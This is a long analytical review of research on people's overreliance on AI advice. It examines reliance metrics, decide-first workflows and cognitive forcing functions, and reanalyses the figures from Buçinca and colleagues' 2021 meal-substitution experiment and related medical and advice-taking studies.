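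Many of these papers name appropriate reliance as the goal. As *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes, the literature doesn't define the term well, but one common definition is that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. For a question with two answers, this is the same as accuracy, since anyone who follows right advice or rejects wrong advice answers correctly. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) states that its measure of appropriate reliance is decision accuracy. This measure can therefore rise solely because people defer more to a good AI, as in the experiment with written explanations.

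To measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, Schemmer and colleagues excluded cases in which the judge and the AI agreed from the start. If the judge's first answer, the AI's advice and the judge's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. That leaves four outcomes: a judge who was wrong can accept or reject right advice, and a judge who was right can accept or reject wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice she accepts when her first answer was wrong, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice she rejects when her first answer was right.

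Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who never changes an answer has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of 0%, and someone who always switches has the reverse. The two ratios also add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random, such as a judge who decides every disagreement by tossing a coin and scores 50% on both. Discernment is therefore measured by how far the sum exceeds 100%.

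In the experiment that introduced the ratios, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw the classifier's verdict, and could then change their answers. In the group without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to right advice 29.6% of the time. They hardly distinguished between the two, and resisted wrong advice because they resisted most advice. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, which is consistent with the formula. The selected advice was right only half the time, 5.5 points less often than participants' first answers, so switching to it about 29% of the time should lower accuracy by about 1.6 points.

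A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. These participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. This looks like better discernment, but the evidence is weak because the increase in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05). If people's errors were unrelated to the classifier's, the formula would predict a gain of less than one point, smaller than the 2.4 points observed. Some participants may have changed answers that already matched the classifier's, and the ratios don't include those changes.

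Schemmer and colleagues use the two ratios to describe behaviour and a separate test to judge whether reliance is appropriate. People pass if they do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. Under this test, whether a given willingness to switch is appropriate depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. In one case, the loan officer's first judgments are 67% right and the AI is 73% right. If she switches to correct advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time, she ends at 72.1% and fails. At rates of 60% and 45%, she is misled more often but ends at 73.3% and passes. If the two accuracies are swapped, she passes at the lower rates with 74.2% and fails at the higher ones with exactly 73%, which is no better than she would do alone.

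All of these measures depend on how the case turned out. A judge who accepts advice from a system that is right nine times in ten may have chosen sensibly even when the advice is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by comparing the expected scores of the human's and the AI's answers, given the information available. Like Schemmer and colleagues, it counts a decision as reliance on the AI only if the human's own answer would have been different. Comparing expected scores is fairer to the judge, but it requires estimating how good each answer was likely to be.

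### Misled, or wrong already?

At the lower switch rates, the loan officer ends with the AI's wrong answer in 13.5 of the 27 cases where the AI errs. In 9 of those she had made the same mistake herself, and in 4.5 she had been right but switched to the AI's answer. A one-step workflow records only her final answers, so the record would look the same if she had been wrong from the start in all 13.5 cases and the AI had never influenced her.

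The total is enough for someone who only wants to know how many loans went wrong. Schemmer and colleagues see a partly ethical difference between a physician who misses a cancer because of incorrect advice and one who would have missed it anyway. The remedy may differ too, since a warning about the AI's errors could help someone the AI misleads but would do little for someone who makes the same mistake alone. This distinction is why Haduong and Smith (2024) chose the judge-advisor design in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also used a two-step workflow.

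Even with a two-step workflow, researchers can't infer reliance when the first judgment and the advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. In the 9 cases where both are wrong, the officer might have caught her mistake on a second look if the AI had not confirmed it, and the switch rate would not capture that harm.

Researchers who use a one-step workflow can recover part of the missing information by adding a group that gets no advice. If comparable officers working alone make the wrong prediction in 9 of those 27 cases, the additional 4.5 errors estimate the AI's net effect. But this average doesn't show which decisions the AI changed. Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless prefer to study the one-step workflow, because in many real decisions people don't make an independent judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, and because people who record an answer may anchor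 on it.

Researchers comparing the two workflows need measures that exist in both, such as accuracy, the agreement rate and overreliance counted over all matches with wrong advice. If they assign people at random and give everyone the same cases, about as many people in each group should already be prone to the AI's mistakes, so they can attribute a difference in overreliance to the workflow. The loan officer's overreliance is 25% if we count only her switches and 50% if we count every match. Researchers who used the first figure for the two-step group and the second for the one-step group would conclude that deciding first had halved overreliance, even if both groups gave the same final answers.

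## What are cognitive forcing functions, and why might they work?

A cognitive forcing function is a step that people have to complete before they settle on a decision, so that they stop and think instead of accepting the first plausible answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to go through a checklist, take a short diagnostic time-out, or rule out an alternative before she settles on a diagnosis. Designers of AI decision aids later adopted the two-step workflow as another forcing function, in which people make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice.

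### Forcing strategies in medicine

Some forcing functions require no thought. If a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, nobody there can inject one by mistake. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) put this at the strong end of a range that runs through fixed rules to gentle encouragement in *Cognitive debiasing 2*. A cognitive forcing function is weaker than removing the drug, because it works only if the doctor considers the alternatives.

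Croskerry, an emergency physician, had proposed the approach ten years earlier in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments come from errors in thinking, and that doctors can learn to catch these by monitoring their own reasoning. Suppose a doctor sees a broken bone on a hand X-ray, stops looking, and misses a dislocated finger joint. If she knows that people tend to stop at the first finding, she can make it a rule to look for another injury whenever she finds one.

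In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They use the term only for steps taken at the time of the decision. They treat teaching people about biases as a separate approach, and say that medical studies have found it less effective.

The 2013 list of strategies also includes what Croskerry and colleagues call exposure control, which is similar to deciding first. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient. Doctors can also ask patients and colleagues not to mention another doctor's diagnosis until they have formed their own impression. Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published examples.

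### The evidence from medicine

The medical evidence is mixed. A 2016 systematic review covered 28 studies of ways to improve the reasoning of doctors and medical trainees. Guided reflection, a structured re-examination of a case, had the most consistent success, across five studies. Cognitive forcing strategies also improved accuracy and people's judgments of their own confidence. But the studies measured success in different ways and mostly tested doctors early in their careers, so the reviewers called for more research before making firm recommendations.

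Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, found no benefit from teaching medical students these strategies. They gave 145 final-year students a 90-minute seminar on two biases and how to counter them, while 46 others had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, all of them diagnosed test cases in a computer-based exam. Some cases had two correct diagnoses, and 52% of the trained students searched for the second, compared with 48% of the untrained. In other cases, the obvious diagnosis was wrong and an uncommon one was right, and about 45% of each group found it.

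The exam also included cases with only one correct diagnosis, to test whether the training made students search too much. It didn't, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained reported a second diagnosis that wasn't there. Students were at least as likely to add a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one, so getting them to search more would not by itself have made them more accurate.

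This trial is weaker evidence against forcing functions than its title suggests. Sherbino and colleagues didn't assign students at random, and with 46 untrained students they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. They also tested whether students would remember and apply a lesson weeks later, rather than making them complete a step during the case.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, by O'Sullivan and Schofield, came closer to testing such a step. In this randomised trial, participants used a forcing tool while working through online cases. Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2019) describes what appears to be the same trial and reports no measurable overall effect on bias. Clinicians' reasoning did seem to improve in think-aloud interviews, so a tool can evidently make people's thinking look more careful without improving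 their answers.

It is hard to draw a general conclusion from such different studies. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, note that earlier estimates combined workplace tools with educational ones. Graber (2012), in *Cognitive interventions to reduce diagnostic error*, noted that researchers had never tested many of the suggested interventions and had tested the rest mostly on trainees in artificial settings.

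### Quick and slow thinking

The usual argument for forcing functions rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on heuristics (rules of thumb). System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. A doctor may recognise a common rash at a glance but have to work through an unusual poisoning step by step. Buçinca and colleagues stress that fast thinking is usually good enough and is a large part of expertise. It leads to mistakes when a case only looks familiar.

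Many AI systems explain their recommendations, on the assumption that people will read each explanation and notice when the reasoning is bad. Buçinca and colleagues think this is unlikely, because checking every explanation takes effort. They suggest that people instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation may then increase trust regardless of what it says. A forcing function should, in theory, push people to examine each case.

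This argument assumes that fast thinking causes the errors and that slower thinking would correct them. Sherbino and colleagues doubt both assumptions. In other research on a Canadian licensing exam, they found that slower diagnoses were less accurate in both simple and complex cases. This finding fits poorly with the view that haste causes most errors, though it doesn't show that slowing down causes them, since doctors who know the answer also give it sooner.

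The other possibility is that the doctor doesn't know enough, in which case a time-out won't help her. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent gains. This suggests that a forcing function can help people catch mistakes in AI advice only if they know enough to spot them once they look.

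### Four ways in which deciding first could work

Dual-process theory implies that people should think harder, but it doesn't explain why making a first judgment in particular would help. There are at least four possible mechanisms, and they predict different results.

One reason deciding first might help is that the person has no anchor while she thinks. If she sees the AI's answer at the start, she may look mainly for reasons to accept it, or adjust too little from it. Buçinca and colleagues give this as the reason for asking people to decide first, and cite earlier work in which people made better decisions that way. Removing the anchor protects her from a wrong answer but also means a right one can't guide her initial thinking, though she can still adopt it when she sees it afterwards.

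A first judgment also gives the decision-maker a hypothesis to check the advice against. When the AI's answer differs from hers, she knows that at least one answer is wrong and can go back to the evidence. This should help her reject wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, as long as she made a serious first attempt.

Disagreement might also make her curious. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to wonder why the AI gave a different answer and to read its explanation more closely. But if the AI's explanations sound equally convincing for right and wrong answers, closer reading could make her accept more of both.

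The last mechanism is commitment, which leads her to defend her answer because it is hers. Buçinca and colleagues mention evidence that people may resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their initial idea. A two-step workflow makes every such contradiction obvious. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue that an existing opinion can affect how people weigh others' opinions even when they aren't being stubborn. In either case, she will reject more advice, both right and wrong.

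The table compares each mechanism with showing the advice straight away.

| Mechanism | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor during the first judgment | Less pull towards the right answer, though the person can still adopt it later | Less pull towards the wrong answer |
| A hypothesis to check against | About as much acceptance, or more | More rejection |
| Curiosity about disagreement | More acceptance if the explanation is convincing | More rejection if the explanation exposes the mistake |
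| Commitment to one's own answer | More rejection | More rejection |

Since all four mechanisms can reduce overreliance, we can't tell from a fall in overreliance which one caused it. The loan officer in the earlier example reached 72.1% accuracy by switching to right advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time. If commitment halved both rates, she would follow half as much wrong advice but reach only 69.6%. If checking changed the rates to 50% and 10%, she would reach 77.2%. Neither checking nor curiosity helps when she and the AI make the same mistake, because no disagreement prompts her to look again.

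### Advice before or after an opinion

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies that compared forming an opinion first with seeing advice first. The advice came from people, not an AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments, in which participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph. In one, with 605 people, half got the advice before they saw the photograph. The others guessed, saw the advice, and could then revise. Everyone read that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

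People who saw the advice first ended up near it less often than those who had already guessed, although they should end up close to it if advice acts as an anchor. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. People who saw the advice first were less confident in it and moved a little above or below it. Those who had already guessed trusted the advice when it was close to their guess and tended to ignore it when it was far away.

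Another experiment, with 1,232 people, included bad advice. For example, a participant might read that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw such advice first stayed too close to it, which made their guesses less accurate. People who guessed first were less affected by the bad advice and didn't move away from the good advice, so they were more accurate overall. Both groups did better than people who got no advice.

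This supports the idea that a first judgment works as a check on advice. If guessing first had only committed people to their own answers, they would have rejected good advice too, but those who guessed first ended up closer to it. The check was useful because most people can guess an age reasonably well. Someone with a poor first guess would find good advice far from her own answer and might reject it.

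In a further study, people who had seen the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people stop thinking once they have an answer. Perhaps they stop only when they have a reason to trust the source, such as its stated accuracy.

These results also differ from those of the calorie experiments, in which students made equally large errors whether they typed a first estimate or saw the food's name together with the advice. One possible reason is that Rader and colleagues showed the advice before the photograph, earlier than a normal one-step workflow would. Their comparison may therefore exaggerate what designers would gain by asking for a first judgment.

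Thinking a decision through before asking for advice may have a drawback. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) propose that people who do this are more likely to tell their advisors what they think. The advisors may then anchor on that opinion, so their advice is no longer independent.

### Can more time reduce anchoring?

People may also anchor on AI advice because they don't have enough time to adjust away from it. Lieder and his co-workers model anchoring as a sensible use of limited time and effort, in which people start from a number and stop adjusting when further thought isn't worthwhile. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether extra time would make people anchor less on an AI's recommendation. The study used a one-step workflow throughout, so it tested the anchoring explanation but not the effect of deciding first.

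In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They practised on 15 cases and read that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction in eight of these cases. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI in about 10% of the other cases, however long they had.

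So more time seemed to help people reject wrong advice without making them reject more of the rest of the advice. But the evidence is limited. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and Rastogi and colleagues did not report accuracy.

The second experiment had 479 participants and gave a less encouraging result. The AI now lacked three useful facts about each student that participants could see. It was right 60% of the time, though participants again read that it was 85% accurate. Of the five groups, one worked without the AI, one had 18 seconds for every case, and one had 10 or 25 seconds at random. The other two had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these also saw whether the confidence was low or high.

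| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on AI confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time based on AI confidence, with confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. In the cases in the right-hand column, people were right 37.5% of the time with 25 seconds and 36.4% with 18 seconds. Only the group that saw the AI's confidence did clearly better. When the AI was highly confident and people had just 10 seconds, the group that didn't see its confidence agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the 18-second group. The anchoring account predicts the opposite, that people agree more under time pressure. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that this group had come to distrust the AI.

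### Is following the AI a bias?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling this behaviour a bias. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, people spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Any influence from the wheel is a mistake because it carries no information about Africa, whereas a recommendation from an AI that is supposedly 85% accurate carries a great deal of information. Anyone who uses the recommendation will do worse when it is wrong and better when it is right.

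We can test this objection with Rastogi and colleagues' own model. They describe a judge who combines three kinds of evidence, each as odds in favour of an answer:

final odds = (odds from the case data)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An unbiased judge has all three exponents equal to 1, and anchoring bias means β is greater than 1. If the AI is 85% accurate for passes and fails alike, its advice contributes odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The judge should therefore overrule the AI only if she would be more than 85% sure of her own answer without its advice.

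For the eight reversed predictions, Rastogi and colleagues chose cases in which the AI had originally given the correct answer a probability of 60% to 80%. A participant who read the data as well as the AI did would have odds of at most 4 to 1 in favour of the correct answer. If she believed the stated accuracy, the reversed advice would outweigh those odds, and she should have followed all eight wrong predictions. Participants rejected between 48% and 67% of them, which suggests that they gave the AI's advice less weight than the model recommends.

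The calculation isn't conclusive. Participants may have doubted the 85% figure or been more confident than the AI. The calculation also treats the advice as independent of the student data, as the model does, although the AI had used the same data. If participants knew this and could read the data just as well, they would have learned little from the AI's prediction. Still, the experiments don't establish that people gave the advice too much weight. The effect of time doesn't establish this either, because even a judge who weighs everything correctly will overrule the AI more often once she has had time to find good reasons.

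Collins also notices that the groups in the second experiment that followed wrong advice less often also followed right advice less often. The published figures support this for the group that saw the AI's confidence. In about a quarter of all cases, the AI was wrong and had low confidence, and this group was 7.4 percentage points more accurate in those cases than the 18-second group. That alone should have raised its overall accuracy by 1.9 points, but the overall difference was only 0.4 points. The group must therefore have been about 2 points less accurate than the 18-second group in the remaining cases, where the AI was usually right.

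Collins objects to treating every drop in agreement as the cure for a bias. This isn't an argument against deciding first, since the person still gets the advice and can give it whatever weight it deserves. People probably do anchor to some extent, because judges in other experiments moved towards advice even when they had been told it was useless.

### Is the advice worth checking?

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of doing the task or verifying the answer against what they would gain by being right. If a calorie estimate comes with a list of ingredients and their calories, checking the list takes about as much work as making an estimate from scratch, so many people will skip the check.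 On this view, overreliance is a choice, and people choose differently when the effort or the reward changes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also showed its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. The researchers counted it as overreliance whenever a participant chose the same wrong exit as the AI.

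Among 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which take much more work to solve alone. Overreliance was higher when the route appeared as written directions ("left, left, up") than when it was highlighted. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Another 114 people relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

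In these experiments, people became better at rejecting wrong advice without any forcing function. But mazes are unusually easy to check, because a line through a wall proves the answer is wrong. An explanation of a diagnosis or a loan decision rarely contains such proof, and a clear display may only make a bad argument easier to read.

The cost-benefit account offers another explanation of why forcing functions might work. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they change how much effort it takes to engage with the task. If a person has to solve the problem before she sees the advice, she can no longer save that effort by relying on the AI, and comparing the two answers takes little more. This works only if she makes a real attempt, and the easiest way to meet the requirement is to enter anything and wait for the AI. If the account is right, deciding first should help most with tasks that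 people can do themselves with moderate effort, and help little when the task is so hard that the first judgment is a guess.

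## What did the first test of cognitive forcing with AI advice find?

The claim that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance on AI goes back to the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They compared showing people the AI's advice straight away with three forcing functions, one of which had people decide before seeing the advice. With forcing, people did much better when the AI was wrong, but they were no more accurate overall.

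### The meal task

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to lower its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. They picked one of about ten ingredients to remove, then one of about ten replacements. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so a random guess at which to remove would be right 10% of the time.

The second choice, the replacement ingredient, was much harder to get right without help. Buçinca and colleagues ranked replacements by a score that combined the reduction in carbohydrates with the proportion of flavour molecules the two ingredients share. Few people could work out that score from a photograph, so the choice of ingredient to remove is the better test of whether people could catch the AI's mistakes.

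The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. In 25% of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few. If it missed the rice, for example, an attentive participant could notice that rice was on the plate but not on the AI's list.

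The experiment compared six designs.

| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestions and explanation straight away |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Advice on request | A button that revealed the suggestions and explanation |
| Deciding first | The photograph alone, then the suggestions and explanation after a first judgment, with a chance to revise |
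| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestions and explanation after 30 seconds |

The last three are the forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a hypothesis of their own during the wait.

They recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, chose to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, and another 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't report. The other 199 each judged two blocks of 12 meals, with a different design in each block. Each participant earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus, so a right answer on any one meal was worth almost nothing. According to the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, such low stakes give people little reason to check advice.

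### Fewer wrong answers copied, but no gain overall

The table combines the two designs that showed explained advice immediately into one group and the three forcing functions into another. The figures are averages adjusted for differences between participants, except those in the third row, which follow from the first two rows because the AI was right in 75% of cases.

| Result | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
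|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, explained advice reduced the share of correct answers from nearly half without AI to only 8%, even though people could have spotted the mistake from the list of recognised ingredients. Cognitive forcing raised the share to 27%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy.

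With cognitive forcing, overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, measured by how often people chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI. This measure includes people who would have chosen that ingredient anyway. When the replacement also had to match, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The finding that forcing reduces overreliance therefore depends on the choice of ingredient.

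Across all cases, forcing made no significant difference to performance. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted an improvement both when the AI was wrong and overall, but they report that the results supported only the first prediction. A 19-point gain in the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only one. Accuracy must therefore have fallen by about 5 points where the AI was right, as the calculated row shows. This figure is approximate because it comes from rounded and adjusted averages with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, and the true loss could be close to zero.

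If the loss is real, forcing suits this AI better than it would suit a more accurate one. By the break-even rule, a 19-point gain and a 5-point loss cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points.

Both groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, since the AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Out of 100 meals, people given explained advice missed the right ingredient in about 21 of the 75 where the AI was right and 23 of the 25 where it was wrong. People in the forcing group missed it in about 25 of the 75 and 18 of the 25, so they made most of their mistakes when the AI was right. Some of these mistakes were probably due to carelessness, given how many people the researchers had to exclude.

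### Did people become more selective?

Forcing might have worked simply by making people ignore the AI more often. The no-AI group allows a rough check, assuming that people who ignored the advice did as well as people who had none. To raise accuracy from 8% to 27% where the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs would have had to ignore it in about 46% of cases. Ignoring it equally often where it was right would have cut their accuracy there from 72% to 57%, and their overall accuracy to about 50%. Their actual accuracy was higher, at 67% where the AI was right and 57% overall.

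So people given cognitive forcing seem to have been selective about when to use the advice, which counts in favour of forcing even though overall accuracy didn't rise. But they may not have examined the AI's reasoning. They could have produced the same pattern by asking for advice only when they were unsure, or by keeping their first answer whenever they felt confident.

The kind of mistakes the AI made may also have helped participants catch them. People without AI were right on 49% of the meals the AI got wrong and about 40% of those it got right, so the AI's errors were, if anything, on easier meals. When an AI fails mostly on cases that people also find hard, they can catch fewer of its errors.

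### Why the result is not specific to deciding first

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions. The 27% combines people who decided first, people who clicked a button and people who waited 30 seconds, so we can't tell from this experiment how much deciding first contributed.

The experiment was also too small to rank the three forcing designs. Participants made 663 decisions in which the AI was wrong and its advice was available. At three such decisions per block, this comes to about 221 blocks, or roughly 44 for each of the five designs with AI. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between deciding first and waiting. It could just as easily have missed one between the two designs without forcing, which didn't differ significantly either, although one of them showed the AI's confidence when that confidence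 was low.

Every AI design included an explanation, and people in the forcing designs could see the same explanations as those in the other AI designs. The experiment therefore shows what forcing adds to explained advice, and it could add more or less to a recommendation without an explanation. Later summaries can obscure this, as when *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, describes cognitive forcing as reducing automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically) more reliably than explanations do.

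It is also unclear why forcing had this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making the task harder, but participants rated its difficulty about the same with explained advice (2.86 on a five-point scale) as with forcing (2.84). These ratings are equally hard to reconcile with the theory that forcing makes people think harder, though people may be poor judges of their own effort.

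Buçinca and colleagues name the single, non-critical task as a key limitation. They expect the effect to generalise because experts making important decisions also use mental shortcuts. That is a reason to test forcing with experts, but the effect might not be the same. Doctors and judges know more than these crowdworkers and have more to lose, and a real AI would make less uniform mistakes. Later experiments, some with clinicians, have had mixed results.

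### Do people dislike what helps them?

After each block, participants rated the system on several five-point scales. The study is often cited as evidence that people perform best with the designs they like least.

| Rating (1 to 5) | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
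| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Participants' ratings of explained advice with and without forcing differed significantly only in complexity. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the interventions, which is a stronger claim than these averages support. Participants were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs again, but still rated them above the middle of the scale and above working alone.

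The main evidence for the trade-off is a set of correlations. Participants who trusted and liked a system more were less accurate when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient in those cases. But such correlations can arise even if the design has no effect, because people who trust the AI will follow it more often, including when it is wrong, whichever interface they use. Having no AI at all was the clearest case of an unpopular design with good results. People rated it hardest and liked it least, yet they made the best choices where the AI would have misled them, although they did worst over all cases.

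Lower usability could still matter outside an experiment, where people can stop using a tool that annoys them. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may tolerate extra steps, but users of consumer products typically abandon systems that require effort. This experiment can't test that prediction, because participants had to finish the task to be paid.

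### Need for cognition

People who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition, might benefit more from a step that requires thought. Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that this could increase inequality, because an intervention that helps everyone can still widen a gap if it most helps the people who were already doing better. They gave participants four questions from the standard need for cognition questionnaire and split them into high and low groups at the median score.

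The high group found the right ingredient in 67% of all cases, compared with 44% for the low group. The table shows how each group did when the AI was wrong. An asterisk marks a significant difference between explained advice with and without forcing.

| Result when the AI was wrong | High group, no forcing | High group, forcing | Low group, no forcing | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
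| Right ingredient | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |

Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. Only the high group improved significantly on the complete answer, and only the high group copied the AI's wrong ingredient significantly less often. Across all cases, forcing did not significantly change either group's accuracy.

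Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefited the high group more, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems because they analysed the groups separately. Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the effects differ. Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group, and judging by the standard errors, that 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

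The people who enjoy thinking copied the AI's mistakes more often, 77% of the time without forcing compared with 50% in the low group. The low group more often chose a different wrong ingredient. By the same calculation as before, when the AI was right and its suggestion was on the screen, the low group found the right ingredient only 57% of the time, compared with 85% for the high group. Part of the difference between the groups may come from how carefully they did the task, which could have little to do with how they use advice.

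People high in need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less than explained advice (3.56 against 3.89), liked them less (3.44 against 3.75) and found them more complex. The low group's ratings didn't differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people low in need for cognition might accept and benefit from stricter forcing, but their experiment didn't test this.

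Later evidence on the trait is mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications with various kinds of AI information. They didn't use forcing functions, and they found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low scores. They suggest, based on earlier work, that the trait matters mainly when people have to do something extra, such as open an explanation or revise a first decision. They describe a music-recommendation study in which explanations that users had to open raised confidence among people with low scores and lowered it among people with high scores. A follow-up in which the explanations were always visible found no such effect. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three forcing interventions failed,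 particularly among people with low scores.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) had 142 people choose exercises for fictional clients with different kinds of AI help. When people had to click a button to see the advice, those low in need for cognition seldom did, and those high in need for cognition were more than twice as likely to. A design meant to make people engage with advice may therefore lead many of them to decide without it.

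The 2021 paper had proposed using forcing only where it was likely to improve the decision, to limit annoyance. The 2026 study tested a broader version of this idea, using a program that learned to choose, case by case, between no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and advice on request. Deciding first was not among the options. In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate when the program chose the help than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% by themselves and 71% for the AI. But the researchers had told the program whether the AI was right in each case, which is information no real system has. The program learned to withhold wrong advice and show right advice, so the results indicate how well such a system could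 do if it could always identify the AI's errors.

### A small nudge with a large effect?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, cited reduced overreliance on AI as one example in a post about cognitive forcing. She is wary of what she calls an air of "small nudge, big effect" around such findings. If researchers mainly conclude that people should stop and think, they may overlook that people are thoughtless for different reasons and react differently to being interrupted. She expects the harder problems to be those where people do think but start from mistaken beliefs.

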